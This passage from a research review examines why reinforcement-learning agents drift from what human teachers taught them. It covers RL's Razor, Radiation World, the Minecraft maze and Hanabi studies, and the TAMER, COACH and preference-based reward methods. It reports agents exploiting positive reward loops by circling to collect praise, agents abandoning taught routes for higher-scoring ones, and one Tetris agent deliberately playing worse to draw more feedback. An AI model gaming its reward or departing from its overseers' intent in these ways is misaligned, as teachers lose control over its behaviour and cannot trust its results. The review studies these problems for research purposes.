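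Suppose people solve a problem correctly 80% of the time. A model that reasons exactly like the successful people, but gets the problem right 99% of the time, has a divergence of 0.43 from them. At 99.99%, the divergence is 1.34, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. The model still reasons the way people do, and it drifts on this measure only because it makes fewer mistakes.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come from the answers alone. They reply that human reasoning leads to wrong answers on problems people can't solve, so a model that wrote the same reasoning but then gave right answers would be using the words in a new sense. But a model could also find new reasoning and explain it in plain language, as mathematicians do when they solve an open problem.

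Their experiments bear more directly on practice. They report that models drifted more under reward training than under fine-tuning when the task was new to them and training could not simply bring out an existing skill. Separate runs that started from the same model and used the same data also developed different language. They do not establish how much drift a typical task requires.

### RL's Razor

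Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reward training tends to pick solutions close to the starting model, even with no penalty for moving away from it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning across dozens of training settings. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure.

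The models could learn the new tasks through either reward training or fine-tuning. Those trained with reward kept nearly all of their earlier performance on unrelated tests, while the fine-tuned ones lost much of theirs. The amount of forgetting depended closely on the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task.

A small experiment with images of handwritten digits illustrates the explanation. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. Suppose a network is given an image of a 4 and assigns a probability of 0.3 to "4", 0.1 to "8" and 0.6 to odd digits. Reward training samples the network's own answers and reinforces the correct ones in proportion to how often they come up, which leads to probabilities of 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "8". The KL divergence from the original probabilities is then 0.92. Fine-tuning on examples that always say "8" would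 also make the network correct every time, but the divergence would be 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy closest to the original model among those that always pass. They also checked that learning from its own answers kept the model close. A version that learned only from the model's correct answers stayed about as close as the standard algorithm. A method that used wrong answers but took all its examples from outside the model behaved like fine-tuning. In the digit experiment, fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the network's own predictions caused even less forgetting than reward training.

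This is reassuring for behaviours that earn equal reward, but much less so for a teacher who faces a return gap. Suppose an agent in Radiation World takes the long route 95% of the time, and a researcher rewrites the reward so that only the short route passes. The closest policy that always passes takes the short route every time, so even the smallest change that satisfies the reward completely removes the behaviour the teacher wanted.

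The average KL divergence can also be small when a model's behaviour has changed a lot on a few prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues average the divergence over all the prompts in the new task. If, on one prompt in a hundred, a model goes from choosing some behaviour 1% of the time to choosing it 90% of the time, and nothing else changes, the divergence on that prompt is about 2.2 by their measure, but the average is only 0.02. Gao and colleagues similarly warn, about their own use of KL divergence, that a tiny but well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially.

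The tests of forgetting would also miss some kinds of drift. They measured whether the models could still answer questions, write code and follow instructions, so a model that had started switching languages in its reasoning, as DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model did, might have passed them all. If mixing languages made correct answers even slightly more common on problems DeepSeek's model couldn't reliably solve, training would have reinforced it. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked with fairly small models, and say they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest ones.

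### Raters and interactive teachers

A rater's experience has little in common with that of Krening's participants, who told an agent to go right and watched whether it did. Stiennon and colleagues sent their raters large batches of comparisons and retrained the models between batches. A rater might later see summaries from the new policy, mixed with others from older policies and from Reddit users, but could not trace any change in the summaries to their own choices. The full set contained 64,832 comparisons, so each choice had very little influence.

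The researchers also limited what the raters could teach. They gave the raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers' judgements. A rater with unusual taste in summaries would have come under pressure to change it.

Krening's claim that teachers may end up frustrated and powerless therefore doesn't easily apply to raters, who never gave the model an instruction it could disregard. Users are the ones who notice the drift. Sullivan and Koller describe people's frustration with the prose of recent models, which has led some to share "Claudish-to-English" translators for the idiosyncratic style of Anthropic's Claude. One example turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge".

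## What teachers feel when an agent ignores them

A person who instructs an agent directly can see whether it obeys. Krening expected teachers to feel frustrated and powerless if their instructions stopped mattering in the long run. In several experiments, novices described how they felt while training agents that followed instructions quickly, slowly, unreliably or only indirectly.

### Critique and advice in Radiation World

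In Krening's first study, 24 novices each trained two agents in Radiation World by talking to them. One agent learned from critique through Policy Shaping, which treats praise and criticism as evidence about the best action. The other followed advice about which way to move. Half the participants trained the critique agent first.

Participants could phrase their critique however they liked, for example "Good job" or "You're wasting time", and software classified each remark as positive or negative. With the advice agent, they were supposed to use only the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". They practised before training each agent.

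After working with each agent, participants rated five things from 0 to 10: how intelligent the agent was, how well it performed, how frustrating it was, how clearly it used their input (transparency) and how quickly it responded (immediacy). The advice agent was rated better on all five, and every difference was statistically significant. Krening plots the ratings without listing the averages, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size. The advice agent also took less time to train, finished the task in fewer steps and earned more reward, although participants gave both agents about the same amount of input.

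The participants also explained their ratings in their own words. Feigh and Krening identified three main sources of frustration in these comments: feeling powerless, not understanding the agent's choices, and being unable to give more complex instructions. One participant felt "powerless to direct future actions" when training by critique, especially when trying to keep the agent out of the radioactive pit. Another did not understand how the agent would use the critique, and a third wanted to give more complex advice to "help" it. One of the main reasons participants gave for finding an agent intelligent was that it did what it was told.

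The comment about powerlessness matches Krening's prediction in wording but has a different cause. Critique comes after an action, so a participant who saw the agent heading for the pit couldn't warn it and could only say "bad" after it jumped. A teacher who faces drift has already given the instruction and seen the agent follow it, but later sees the agent do something else.

Advice and critique also differed in when teachers gave them, the words they used and how much information they carried. The advice agent kept moving in the advised direction for several steps, so its teacher didn't have to repeat the same word. The software may also have misread some of the critique, and an agent that classifies "You're wasting time" as praise will look as if it is ignoring its teacher. People may also have preferred the agent that succeeded more often. The study is good evidence that novices prefer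 giving this kind of advice to this kind of critique, but it can't show how much of their frustration came from being ignored.

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) compared critique with advice without the complication of speech. They asked 20 novices to help an agent drive an underpowered car out of a valley. The car could escape only by rocking back and forth to build up speed. Ten participants pressed keys to send the car left or right, and the agent always obeyed on its next step. The other ten approved or disapproved of the agent's last action, adding a point to its reward or taking one away.

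The participants who gave advice thought the agent followed them better, but the evidence for this is weak. The p-value was 0.1146, meaning a difference at least this large would turn up about 11% of the time if the teaching method had no effect. Researchers usually require less than 5%. Bignold and colleagues call the result significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146, the value they obtained.

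The difference in accuracy was much clearer. Advice was correct about twice as often as critique, probably because participants had half a second to respond to each step. A late "left" was usually still right for the next step, but a late "no" could punish an action the participant had not meant to criticise. An agent trained by critique might therefore seem to ignore its teacher when it has learned from a remark that arrived too late.

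### Influence and control

The participant who felt powerless could influence the agent but not control it. *From Evaluating to Teaching*, by Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, defines human control as the teacher's capacity to ensure that the robot carries out a desired behaviour. A teacher who can say only "good" or "bad" may make a move to the right more likely next time, but can't make the robot move to the right immediately. The researchers argue that teachers should have this control whenever they need it.

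One system lets the teacher choose the robot's action at any time. The robot also proposes actions and carries them out after a short wait unless the teacher stops it. One teacher used the system to train a robot that helped children with an educational activity. She supervised 25 sessions, about an hour and a half of teaching in total. The robot then worked on its own and chose a mix of actions similar to the one it had used under her supervision.

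The teacher had control from the first session, but she said she only began to trust the robot in the last few sessions and never trusted it fully. Control may matter most before a teacher can predict what the robot will do. This is one person's experience, so we can't tell how common it is.

Control also makes demands on the teacher, who has to watch each proposal and react before the robot acts. This is impractical for a car that needs to brake in an emergency. The teacher in this study also made a few mistakes. She could delete them from the robot's training data, but the robot had no way to apologise to a child for a wrong action.

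By this definition, a teacher in Radiation World has control if the agent goes right whenever she says "right", even if she has no control over where it goes after she leaves. The robot that worked with children learned its policy from the teacher's choices, so it had no separate reward function that ranked other behaviour higher. An agent with a fixed reward function could give its teacher complete control during the lesson and still drift afterwards.

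### Agents that obey late or only sometimes

Krening reported in 2018 that following advice only with some probability made people more frustrated and uncertain, because the agent seemed to disregard them. Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Effect of Interaction Design on the Human Experience with Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, examined this more closely. They gave 24 novices four versions of a Q-learning agent, all of which took spoken advice in the same four words:

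- The one-step agent followed each piece of advice for one step.
- The five-step agent followed it for five steps.
- The delayed agent waited two seconds, then followed the advice for five steps.
- The unreliable agent used a probability to decide whether to follow the advice, over a period of five steps.

This design removes the difference between critique and advice. Feigh and Krening report that the five-step agent gave participants the best experience overall and frustrated them the least. It also earned more reward in less time, and with less advice, than the delayed and unreliable agents. Participants found the delayed agent the most frustrating of the four, and it came last for immediacy, transparency and perceived intelligence.

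Srivastava and colleagues adapted the four agents for two mazes in Minecraft, where the agent had to find a character near the end. Teachers could see the maze from above, with part of it hidden, and from the agent's point of view. They gave advice with the arrow keys. One maze had no hazards, while the other had water that made the agent fail and lose reward if it entered.

| | Krening and Feigh | Maze without water | Maze with water |
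|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| Teacher's view | Complete | Partial | Partial |
| Hazards | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advice | Spoken | Arrow keys | Arrow keys |
| Delayed agent | 2 seconds, then 5 steps | 2 seconds, then 1 step | 2 seconds, then 1 step |
| Most frustrating | Delayed | Unreliable | Unreliable |

The unreliable agent in the mazes had a 60% chance of following each piece of advice. At that rate, a teacher has to give an instruction about 1.7 times on average before the agent follows it, and the agent follows five instructions in a row only about 8% of the time. Participants rated it the worst in both mazes. They found it much more frustrating than the other agents and gave it low scores for intelligence, performance, transparency and response time.

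Participants also gave more advice to the unreliable agent than to the other three, which received roughly equal amounts. In the maze without water, they gave less advice to most of the agents they trained later in the session, which suggests that they were getting tired or losing interest. But they advised the unreliable agent just as much when they trained it later, presumably because they felt they had to.

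When participants explained their rankings of the agents, they linked frustration with compliance more often than with any other feature. Two thirds mentioned compliance after the maze without water. After the maze with water, half mentioned it and 47% mentioned how quickly the agent responded.

The unreliable agent and the one-step agent offer the best comparison for judging how being ignored affects teachers. Both used Feedback Arbitration, an algorithm that consults a teacher when its confidence is low, and both took the same kind of advice from the same people. The five-step agent used Krening's algorithm, which could account for some of its differences from the other two.

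### The disagreement over delays

Krening and Feigh's participants disliked a two-second delay more than anything else, but Srivastava and colleagues recommend a short delay when the teacher can't see everything. In their mazes, people rated the delayed agent about as highly as the one-step and five-step agents. In the maze with water, they found it the least frustrating.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the pause gave teachers time to decide what the agent should do next. This makes sense in a maze where every step can reveal something new. In a fully visible game, the teacher may have planned the whole route before the agent moves, so a pause only slows the teacher down.

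But the reversal can't be attributed to the hidden parts of the maze alone, because the experiments also used different people and games. The delayed agent in the earlier experiment followed each instruction for five steps, so a mistaken instruction could take it further off course. In the mazes, it followed each instruction for one step and stood still while it waited. The earlier participants also spoke their advice, and the time taken by speech recognition may have made two seconds feel much longer.

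The recommendation also has a drawback. In the maze with water, the delayed agent took much longer to train than the one-step agent and performed worse. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the one-step agent was objectively better, since it did well everywhere. The results support the claim that people will tolerate a short delay in a partly hidden maze, but a designer would need a good reason to add that delay to an agent that could respond immediately.

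The delay complicates Krening's account of frustration, because a delayed agent eventually does what it is told. In the fully visible game, an agent that always obeyed late frustrated people more than one that sometimes didn't obey at all. For the first two seconds after saying "right", people may have been unable to tell a slow agent from a disobedient one.

### Disobedience and failure

In both mazes, the unreliable agent also earned significantly less reward than each of the other agents and needed more steps to finish. Feigh and Krening note that people in their own experiment also performed worse with the versions they liked least. The unreliable agent may have frustrated participants because it ignored them, because it kept failing, or both.

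An agent that drifts to the short route in Radiation World still rescues the injured man, and sooner. A teacher who cared only about the rescue might be pleased, but one who wanted the man kept away from the leak might be as frustrated as the participants in the mazes. We can't learn which reaction is more common from experiments in which the agent is both disobedient and incompetent.

The card game Hanabi provides some evidence on whether people dislike an agent they can't direct or understand even when it does well.

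### Partners in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players work together to build five coloured piles of cards in numerical order. The researchers used the two-player version, in which the best possible score is 25. Each player can see the other's cards but not their own, and they can communicate only through a limited number of hints, such as pointing out all of a partner's red cards. Players have to work out why their partner gave a particular hint, so it is hard to play with someone whose reasoning they can't follow.

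Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play three games with each of two programs. SmartBot followed rules a programmer had written. Other-Play was trained by reinforcement learning, using a method meant to prepare it for partners it had never met. The participants didn't know which program they were playing with, and the researchers varied the order.

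Participants' scores did not differ significantly between the two programs, but when asked to compare them directly, participants favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which partner they preferred, trusted and understood. They were split on the eighth, which was about mental workload. Some participants said that Other-Play required little effort because they had given up trying to work with it.

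Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their total scores over three games show how little the points counted:

| Participant | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 |

One participant complained about Other-Play much as a teacher might complain about a disobedient agent: "I gave him information and he just throws it away". But Other-Play may not have ignored the hint. Programs that learn by playing with each other can develop private signals, and some versions of Other-Play use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card. A person who doesn't know this signal will see the agent respond strangely to a clear hint.

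The 19 participants who rated themselves as more experienced judged Other-Play much more harshly than the 10 novices did, but the two groups had similar opinions of SmartBot. Experienced players know what a sensible partner would do, so they may notice more moves that break their expectations. This could be a problem for robots that work with skilled people, who usually have established methods of their own.

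The experiment does more than the maze studies to separate how much people like an agent from how well it scores, but its participants were partners, not teachers. They gave hints about cards, which an agent may reasonably act on in several ways, and neither program learned from the hints. The experiment also compared only one learned program with one rule-based program, so the preference for SmartBot could reflect peculiarities of either.

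### Later Hanabi experiments

A larger experiment weakens the case against learned partners in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight programs, including SmartBot, Other-Play and one that moved at random. Each of the 241 participants played with two of these programs, four games with each.

In the later experiment, people rated Other-Play and SmartBot similarly for teamwork. Siu and colleagues say this largely supports their earlier result, but people in the earlier experiment clearly preferred SmartBot. The change may be due to differences between the two groups of participants. Most of the earlier group considered themselves experienced at Hanabi, and the novices among them rated the two programs about equally. The later group came mainly from a university laboratory's general pool of volunteers.

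Several programs trained with off-belief learning were among the highest rated. This method discourages agents from developing private signals, so their moves depend more on what the game reveals. Reward training can therefore produce partners that people like, and the trouble with Other-Play was probably that it was hard to understand.

The final score again predicted people's opinions poorly, even though participants earned an extra dollar for each point in their average score. With the random program excluded, the correlation between score and teamwork rating was 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in the ratings. The researchers suggest that people react more strongly to moves that look irrational, such as throwing away a card that the program has enough information to identify as playable.

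To find such moves, they gave participants a button to press whenever their partner did something questionable. Of the presses that came after a partner played a card, 43% followed a card the partner knew would fail. This fits the idea that obvious mistakes damage trust. They also estimate that if a partner discarded a known playable card in one percentage point more of its moves, its teamwork rating would fall by nine points on a 35-point scale. This estimate is less reliable because it goes well beyond the range of their data. Apart from the random program, none of the programs made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves when playing with other programs.

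Siu and colleagues also point out that a good move can look like a mistake to a person who can't see far enough ahead. They suggest training agents to avoid such moves or explaining the moves to people beforehand. Avoiding them could mean giving up some points for the sake of a better partnership.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) continues this line of work with questionnaires designed to measure how cooperative a partner seems. In the study, 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based program and a program trained by reinforcement learning. Including a human partner is useful because people find each other frustrating too. But the participants again played with agents that had already finished training.

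### Too short to see drift

Feigh and Krening report that training in the follow-up experiment often took about four minutes and 2 to 10 episodes per agent. An agent could hardly learn from reward to abandon a lesson that quickly. In the earlier Radiation World example, the agent took about 2,040 episodes to switch to the short route, and ten episodes is about 0.5% of that.

The unreliable agent makes its teacher feel ignored, but its disobedience differs from drift in timing and pattern. It disobeys at random from the first minute, so its teacher learns not to rely on it. An agent that drifts obeys at first, then departs from the teacher's instructions in a consistent way. Its teacher might be more upset, having had reason to believe the lesson had worked, or less upset, because the agent is at least predictable and gets the job done.

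Researchers could test this by asking people to teach an agent the long route, letting it train on its own for a few thousand episodes, and then inviting the teachers back to watch. Some teachers would see an agent that had switched to the short route, and others would see one that had stayed on the long route. Both agents would reliably rescue the man, so failure could not explain any difference in the teachers' frustration.

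## Letting the teacher's feedback set the reward

In Radiation World, the agent leaves the long route because the researcher's reward function ranks the short route higher. If the reward came from the teacher instead, a teacher who preferred the long route could give it the highest score, which would remove the return gap that causes drift. This works only if the algorithm interprets praise and criticism as the teacher means them.

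### Feedback as ordinary reward

The simplest method is to add up the teacher's feedback like any other reward. Suppose the teacher gives the agent −1 when it steps off the long route, +2 when it steps back on, and +5 when it reaches the exit with the injured man. Each number is reasonable feedback on what the agent has just done. But the agent gains a point each time it steps off the route and back on, and it can repeat this indefinitely. Without discounting, six of these loops earn more than reaching the exit, and because the episode ends at the exit, endless circling earns more than finishing.

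Discounting prevents this only if it is fairly steep. When the exit is one step away, going straight there returns 5, while making one loop first returns −1 + 2γ + 5γ². Looping first is slightly worse when γ is 0.9, returning 4.85, and better when γ is 0.95, returning 5.41. The two options are equal when γ is about 0.914. After one loop the agent faces the same choice again, so an agent that prefers to loop first will never exit.

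A teacher could break the loop by giving −2 for stepping off the route, so that the rewards for leaving and returning cancel out. The potential-based bonuses of Ng and colleagues have this balance built in. A teacher who reacts to each step would have to keep track of the total reward for every loop the agent might find.

### How often people create loops

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the positive circuits problem and connect it with people's tendency to give the agents they train more praise than criticism. Of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game, but their trainers still gave more praise than criticism.

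The researchers then used feedback from the 19 people who had trained the car. For each person, they fitted a model to predict that person's feedback, then trained a new agent with the model as its reward function. With γ at 1, the agent got the worst possible score with all 19 models, and with γ at 0.99 it did so with 18. Yet for every model, the agent collected more predicted reward per episode with γ at 1 than with γ at 0. The agents stayed in the valley because they had learned to maximise the predicted feedback.

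The 19 people had trained an agent that responded only to immediate feedback, and they might have taught a more far-sighted agent differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment in which 42 people trained a simulated robot to find water on a 30-square grid. Each person's robot used one of five discount factors (γ). The robots did worse as γ rose, and the difference between the lowest setting (0) and the highest (1) was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), even with only 7 to 10 people in each group. Of these trainers, 86.6% created positive circuits.

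Some trainers adapted when γ was high, and those who succeeded gave relatively more criticism than those who failed. One trainer, whose robot had a γ of 0.9, reported that it hardly responded to reward and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked". This trainer could set the reward but still had to work out how to get the robot to respond.

### Praise as a message

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for these loops. When parents give a child candy for using the toilet, they expect the child to conclude that using the toilet is correct, and they are less interested in teaching that it is a good way to get candy. A teacher who uses praise as a message in this way has no reason to check how much total reward it adds up to.

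In their first experiment, 39 people helped train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering a garden. Each dog took a single step, and participants responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). They also judged whether a dog would prefer mixtures of feedback, such as two scoldings and three praises, to no feedback. Thirty-six of the 39 gave feedback that rewarded at least one loop enough that, by their own judgement, a dog would want to repeat it. The longest loop, up the path and back through the garden, earned 1.20 points on average.

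People created loops in two main ways. Fifteen mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 responded to the kind of square the dog had reached. They praised a step onto the path even if the dog was walking away from the house, so it could collect praise by pacing back and forth.

Participants in these tests never saw a dog exploit a loop, so Ho and colleagues ran three more experiments, with 180 people in each, using learners that responded to the feedback. Some learners maximised total feedback, while others treated it as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted. The learner appeared as a dog in two experiments and as a four-year-old boy in the third, where he had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

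People could teach both kinds of learner to stay on the path. People teaching a learner that inferred the desired behaviour could usually teach it the whole task, but those teaching a learner that maximised feedback mostly failed, because it kept collecting praise along the path. They did not reduce their praise for intermediate steps, even after the learner had started to exploit it. The algorithms that were better at maximising reward were harder to teach.

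A reward maximiser could learn the task. A simulated teacher that gave a large reward for reaching the house, and otherwise only punished mistakes, succeeded with every learner. People don't teach this way by default, but they might learn to with more practice than the experiment's ten short rounds.

Letting the teacher set the reward instead of the researcher can therefore leave the original problem unsolved. The teacher's feedback has its own return gap, because circling earns more total reward than the behaviour the teacher was praising. An agent that follows its teacher at first will drift towards circling as it gets better at maximising that total.

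### TAMER

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) introduced a method in which the agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback its teacher would give for action a in state s. The agent chooses the action with the highest prediction and never adds up feedback over time, which is the same as maximising reward with γ = 0. An agent next to the exit predicts −1 for stepping off the route and +5 for finishing, so it finishes. It doesn't count the +2 it could earn by returning to the route.

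*How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) argues that the agent can ignore future rewards because the teacher has already considered the future. A person approves of a step towards the exit because of where it leads. The approval is therefore more like an estimate of the action's Q-value than like the reward for a single step, and an algorithm that added up later approvals would count the same success many times.

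TAMER also has to match each comment with the right action. People take time to react, so if an agent makes several decisions a second, TAMER divides each comment among the actions of the last fraction of a second. In Tetris, the agent makes one choice per piece, where to place it, so the teacher has time to comment before the next piece lands. According to Knox and Stone, agents cleared an average of more than 50 lines by their third game, and learned about ten times faster than the best programs that learned on their own.

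TAMER also removes the return gap, because the agent doesn't use the researcher's reward function. If the teacher has praised "right" and criticised "down" on the first square of Radiation World, the agent will go right. Even if it tried "down" a thousand times, it wouldn't discover that the short route is worth 102 points, because it never receives those points.

However, the agent can't plan. It learns which steps the teacher likes, but not what they are for, so Knox and Stone note that the teacher has to micromanage it. If a wall later blocks the long route, an agent that has learned to go right will keep walking into the wall until someone corrects it. An agent that knew the exit was valuable could look for another way round. A TAMER agent also can't find a better route than its teacher knows, even if the teacher would welcome one.

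### Planning with human feedback

Knox and Stone tried to restore planning by changing when the task ends. In a second version of their grid experiment, a robot that reached the water went back to the start and the session continued as one long task, so reaching the goal no longer cut off future reward. Robots with γ at 0.99 now learned successfully. Further tests suggested that they had also learned more about where the goal was, which could help them if their usual route became blocked.

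This change does not remove every loop. With the feedback from the earlier example, a teacher who gives no feedback on the way and +5 at the end of each 12-step rescue gives about 0.42 points per step. An agent that keeps stepping off the route and back on earns 0.5 points per step, so a far-sighted agent would still circle. If the teacher also gave a point for each correct step, repeated rescues would be worth more than circling.

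Knox and Stone's task was also simple enough for the robot to recalculate the value of every square about 40 times between steps. In larger tasks, an agent usually focuses its updates on states near its current position. When the researchers imposed this limit, performance fell, apparently because people's tendency to praise again interfered with learning. Planning with human feedback is therefore possible, but so far it seems unreliable outside small tasks.

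### Feedback that depends on the learner

TAMER's predictions work best if the teacher gives the same feedback whenever the agent takes the same action in the same state. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people don't always do this. Online participants were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path.

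Each participant saw one of these behaviours in the first two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the feedback, on a scale from −50 to 50, that participants gave for the first step of the detour.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average feedback for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

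The step was an improvement for the bad dog, so people tended to praise it. For the other two dogs, it repeated the same flaw or was a decline, so people tended to criticise it. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback over time, but that could be because they get tired. Tiredness can't explain why the same step would get praise in one group and criticism in another.

This is a single step by a dog whose behaviour the researchers had scripted, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in longer lessons. But the effect is a problem for any algorithm that treats all feedback on an action as evidence about one unchanging judgement, including Policy Shaping, which subtracts "wrong" labels from "right" ones.

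### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people's feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average Q-value of the actions in state s, weighted by how often the current policy chooses them. The advantage is positive if an action is better than the agent's usual behaviour and negative if it is worse.

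Suppose the Q-values reflect what a cautious teacher in Radiation World wants. On the first square, "right" has a Q-value of 10, "down" has 4, and "up", which leads into a wall, has 0.

| Agent's current policy | V | Advantage of "down" | Advantage of "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Up" 90%, "down" 10% | 0.4 | +3.6 | +9.6 |
| "Down" 90%, "right" 10% | 4.6 | −0.6 | +5.4 |
| "Right" 100% | 10 | −6 | 0 |

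While the agent keeps walking into the wall, the teacher praises it for going down, because it has at least started to move. Once the agent can do better, the teacher criticises the same move. The praise for going right also shrinks as the agent goes right more often, and reaches zero when it always does.

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm around this idea, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Whenever the teacher gives feedback f on an action, COACH changes the policy's parameters θ, the numbers that determine how likely each action is:

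change in θ = α × f × ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

Here α is the learning rate, π(a | s) is the probability of the action the agent took, and ∇π(a | s) is the direction in which a change to θ raises that probability fastest. Praise raises the action's probability and criticism lowers it. Dividing by π(a | s) keeps common actions from gaining an advantage just because they receive more feedback.

If f equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change could improve it by the teacher's own standard. Real teachers can only estimate the advantage, because they see the agent's actions but not the probabilities with which it chooses them. The rule tolerates bias that is the same for every action in a state, such as a generous teacher's extra praise. The extra changes cancel out on average, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely.

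### When the teacher stops praising

The advantage also accounts for the fact that a teacher may stop saying "good" after seeing the agent go right ten times in a row, which could otherwise cause drift. Suppose an algorithm treats feedback as reward, counts silence as zero, and looks only one step ahead. If "right" used to earn 1 point each time and the learning rate is 0.1, its estimated value falls to 0.48 after seven silent repetitions. If another action has an estimate of 0.5, the agent switches to it, although the teacher went quiet because the lesson seemed complete.

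Under COACH, silence leaves the policy unchanged, so the teacher can stop commenting without undoing the lesson.

TAMER can avoid the damage from silence by learning only from explicit feedback, but weaker praise can still make it unlearn a behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and they also taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once for staying, and it drove forward. The single reward was less than TAMER had predicted for staying, so TAMER lowered that prediction below its prediction for moving. With COACH, the same reward would have made staying more likely.

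The researchers also used COACH to teach the TurtleBot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined several lessons, because it tended to forget earlier lessons as it learned new ones. The trainer was a member of the research team and deliberately used methods suited to COACH, so this is a demonstration rather than a fair test with ordinary teachers.

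People's praise doesn't fade as completely as the advantage would. In another of Ho and colleagues' experiments, 41 people trained a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve regardless of feedback. Praise for correct intermediate steps declined but was still about 0.43, on a scale with a maximum of 1, after the dog had performed perfectly for seven rounds. Real feedback seems to reflect both improvement and correctness. COACH can cope with this because continued praise only reinforces what the agent already does.

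Trainers also differ in what they mean when they give no feedback, so Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) developed algorithms to infer a trainer's strategy. An agent might also be able to prompt its trainer to give more feedback. In one experiment by Knox and colleagues, a Tetris agent made moves it rated as worse when its trainer's feedback became less frequent. Trainers responded with more feedback, but it was unclear whether the agent ended up playing better. Deliberate mistakes would probably be unwelcome from a household robot that could break things.

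COACH can also cause the loop problem again if it applies each comment to a long series of earlier actions. The algorithm does this with a trace, which multiplies a comment's effect by λ for each step back in time. Suppose the agent gets −1 for leaving the route and +2 for returning on the next step. The decision to leave receives −1 + 2λ in total, which is positive whenever λ exceeds one half. On the TurtleBot, λ was 0.95 for ordinary comments. With a decision every 33 milliseconds, a comment's effect halved in less than 0.5 seconds, so this was a reasonable allowance for the teacher's slow reactions. In a grid game with slow steps, the same setting would reward the agent for leaving the route.

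### Reward models learned from comparisons

TAMER and COACH suit tasks that an agent can learn while someone watches, but many tasks take far longer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, using human judgements on less than 1% of that experience.

Their algorithm shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asks which is better. As in the later work on summaries, a reward model learns to predict the answers, here by assigning a reward to every step. If the rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

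P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If one clip scores two points more than the other, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. The agent trains on the predicted reward at the same time, and new clips come from its latest behaviour. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so that an occasional mistake doesn't distort the model too much.

With 700 comparisons per task, agents nearly matched the performance of standard reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks, although they never saw the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. In Qbert, agents trained with human comparisons failed to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Nobody had to write a formula for a good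 backflip. Similarly, the buyer of a robot housekeeper could recognise well-folded clothes without being able to define them in numbers.

Unlike TAMER, this method lets the agent plan, so the ending of an episode matters again. Comparing clips of equal length shows which clip is better, but not whether either deserves a positive reward. Adding the same constant to every step's reward would leave all the comparisons unchanged, but it could change which route is best. In Radiation World, adding one point per step would give the long route 12 more points and the short one 10, turning totals of 100 and 102 into a tie at 112.

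Christiano and colleagues removed episodes whose length depended on the agent's behaviour, so that the endings wouldn't reveal information about the task. This also means that an agent can't gain or lose reward by finishing early.

### Feedback before training and during it

Christiano and colleagues also tested what happens if the comparisons stop early. One group of agents learned from comparisons gathered throughout training, while another used a reward model trained only on comparisons from the beginning. A program with access to the true reward made the comparisons, so human error could not explain any difference.

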